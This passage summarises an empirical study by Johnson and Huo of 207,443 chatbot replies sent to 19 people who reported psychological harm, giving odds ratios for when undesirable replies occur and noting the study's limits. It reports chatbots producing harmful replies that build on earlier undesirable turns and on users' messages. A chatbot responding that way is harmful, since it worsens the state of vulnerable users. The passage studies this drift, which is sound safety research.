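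To study long conversations, Johnson and Huo analyzed 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who had reported psychological harm. They had published the formula's general predictions 11 months before these data appeared. An undesirable reply was more likely when a larger share of the earlier conversation had been undesirable (odds ratio 4.7) or when the user's last message was undesirable (2.7). The number of earlier turns made no clear difference (1.04).

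This analysis used labels based on the text, not activations, so it doesn't test the vectors in the formula. Some conversations may also have been undesirable throughout, which would produce the first association even if nothing built up over time. Compared with shuffled turns, undesirable replies did cluster within conversations, but the correlation between one reply and the next was only 0.09, too weak to predict much about any particular reply.
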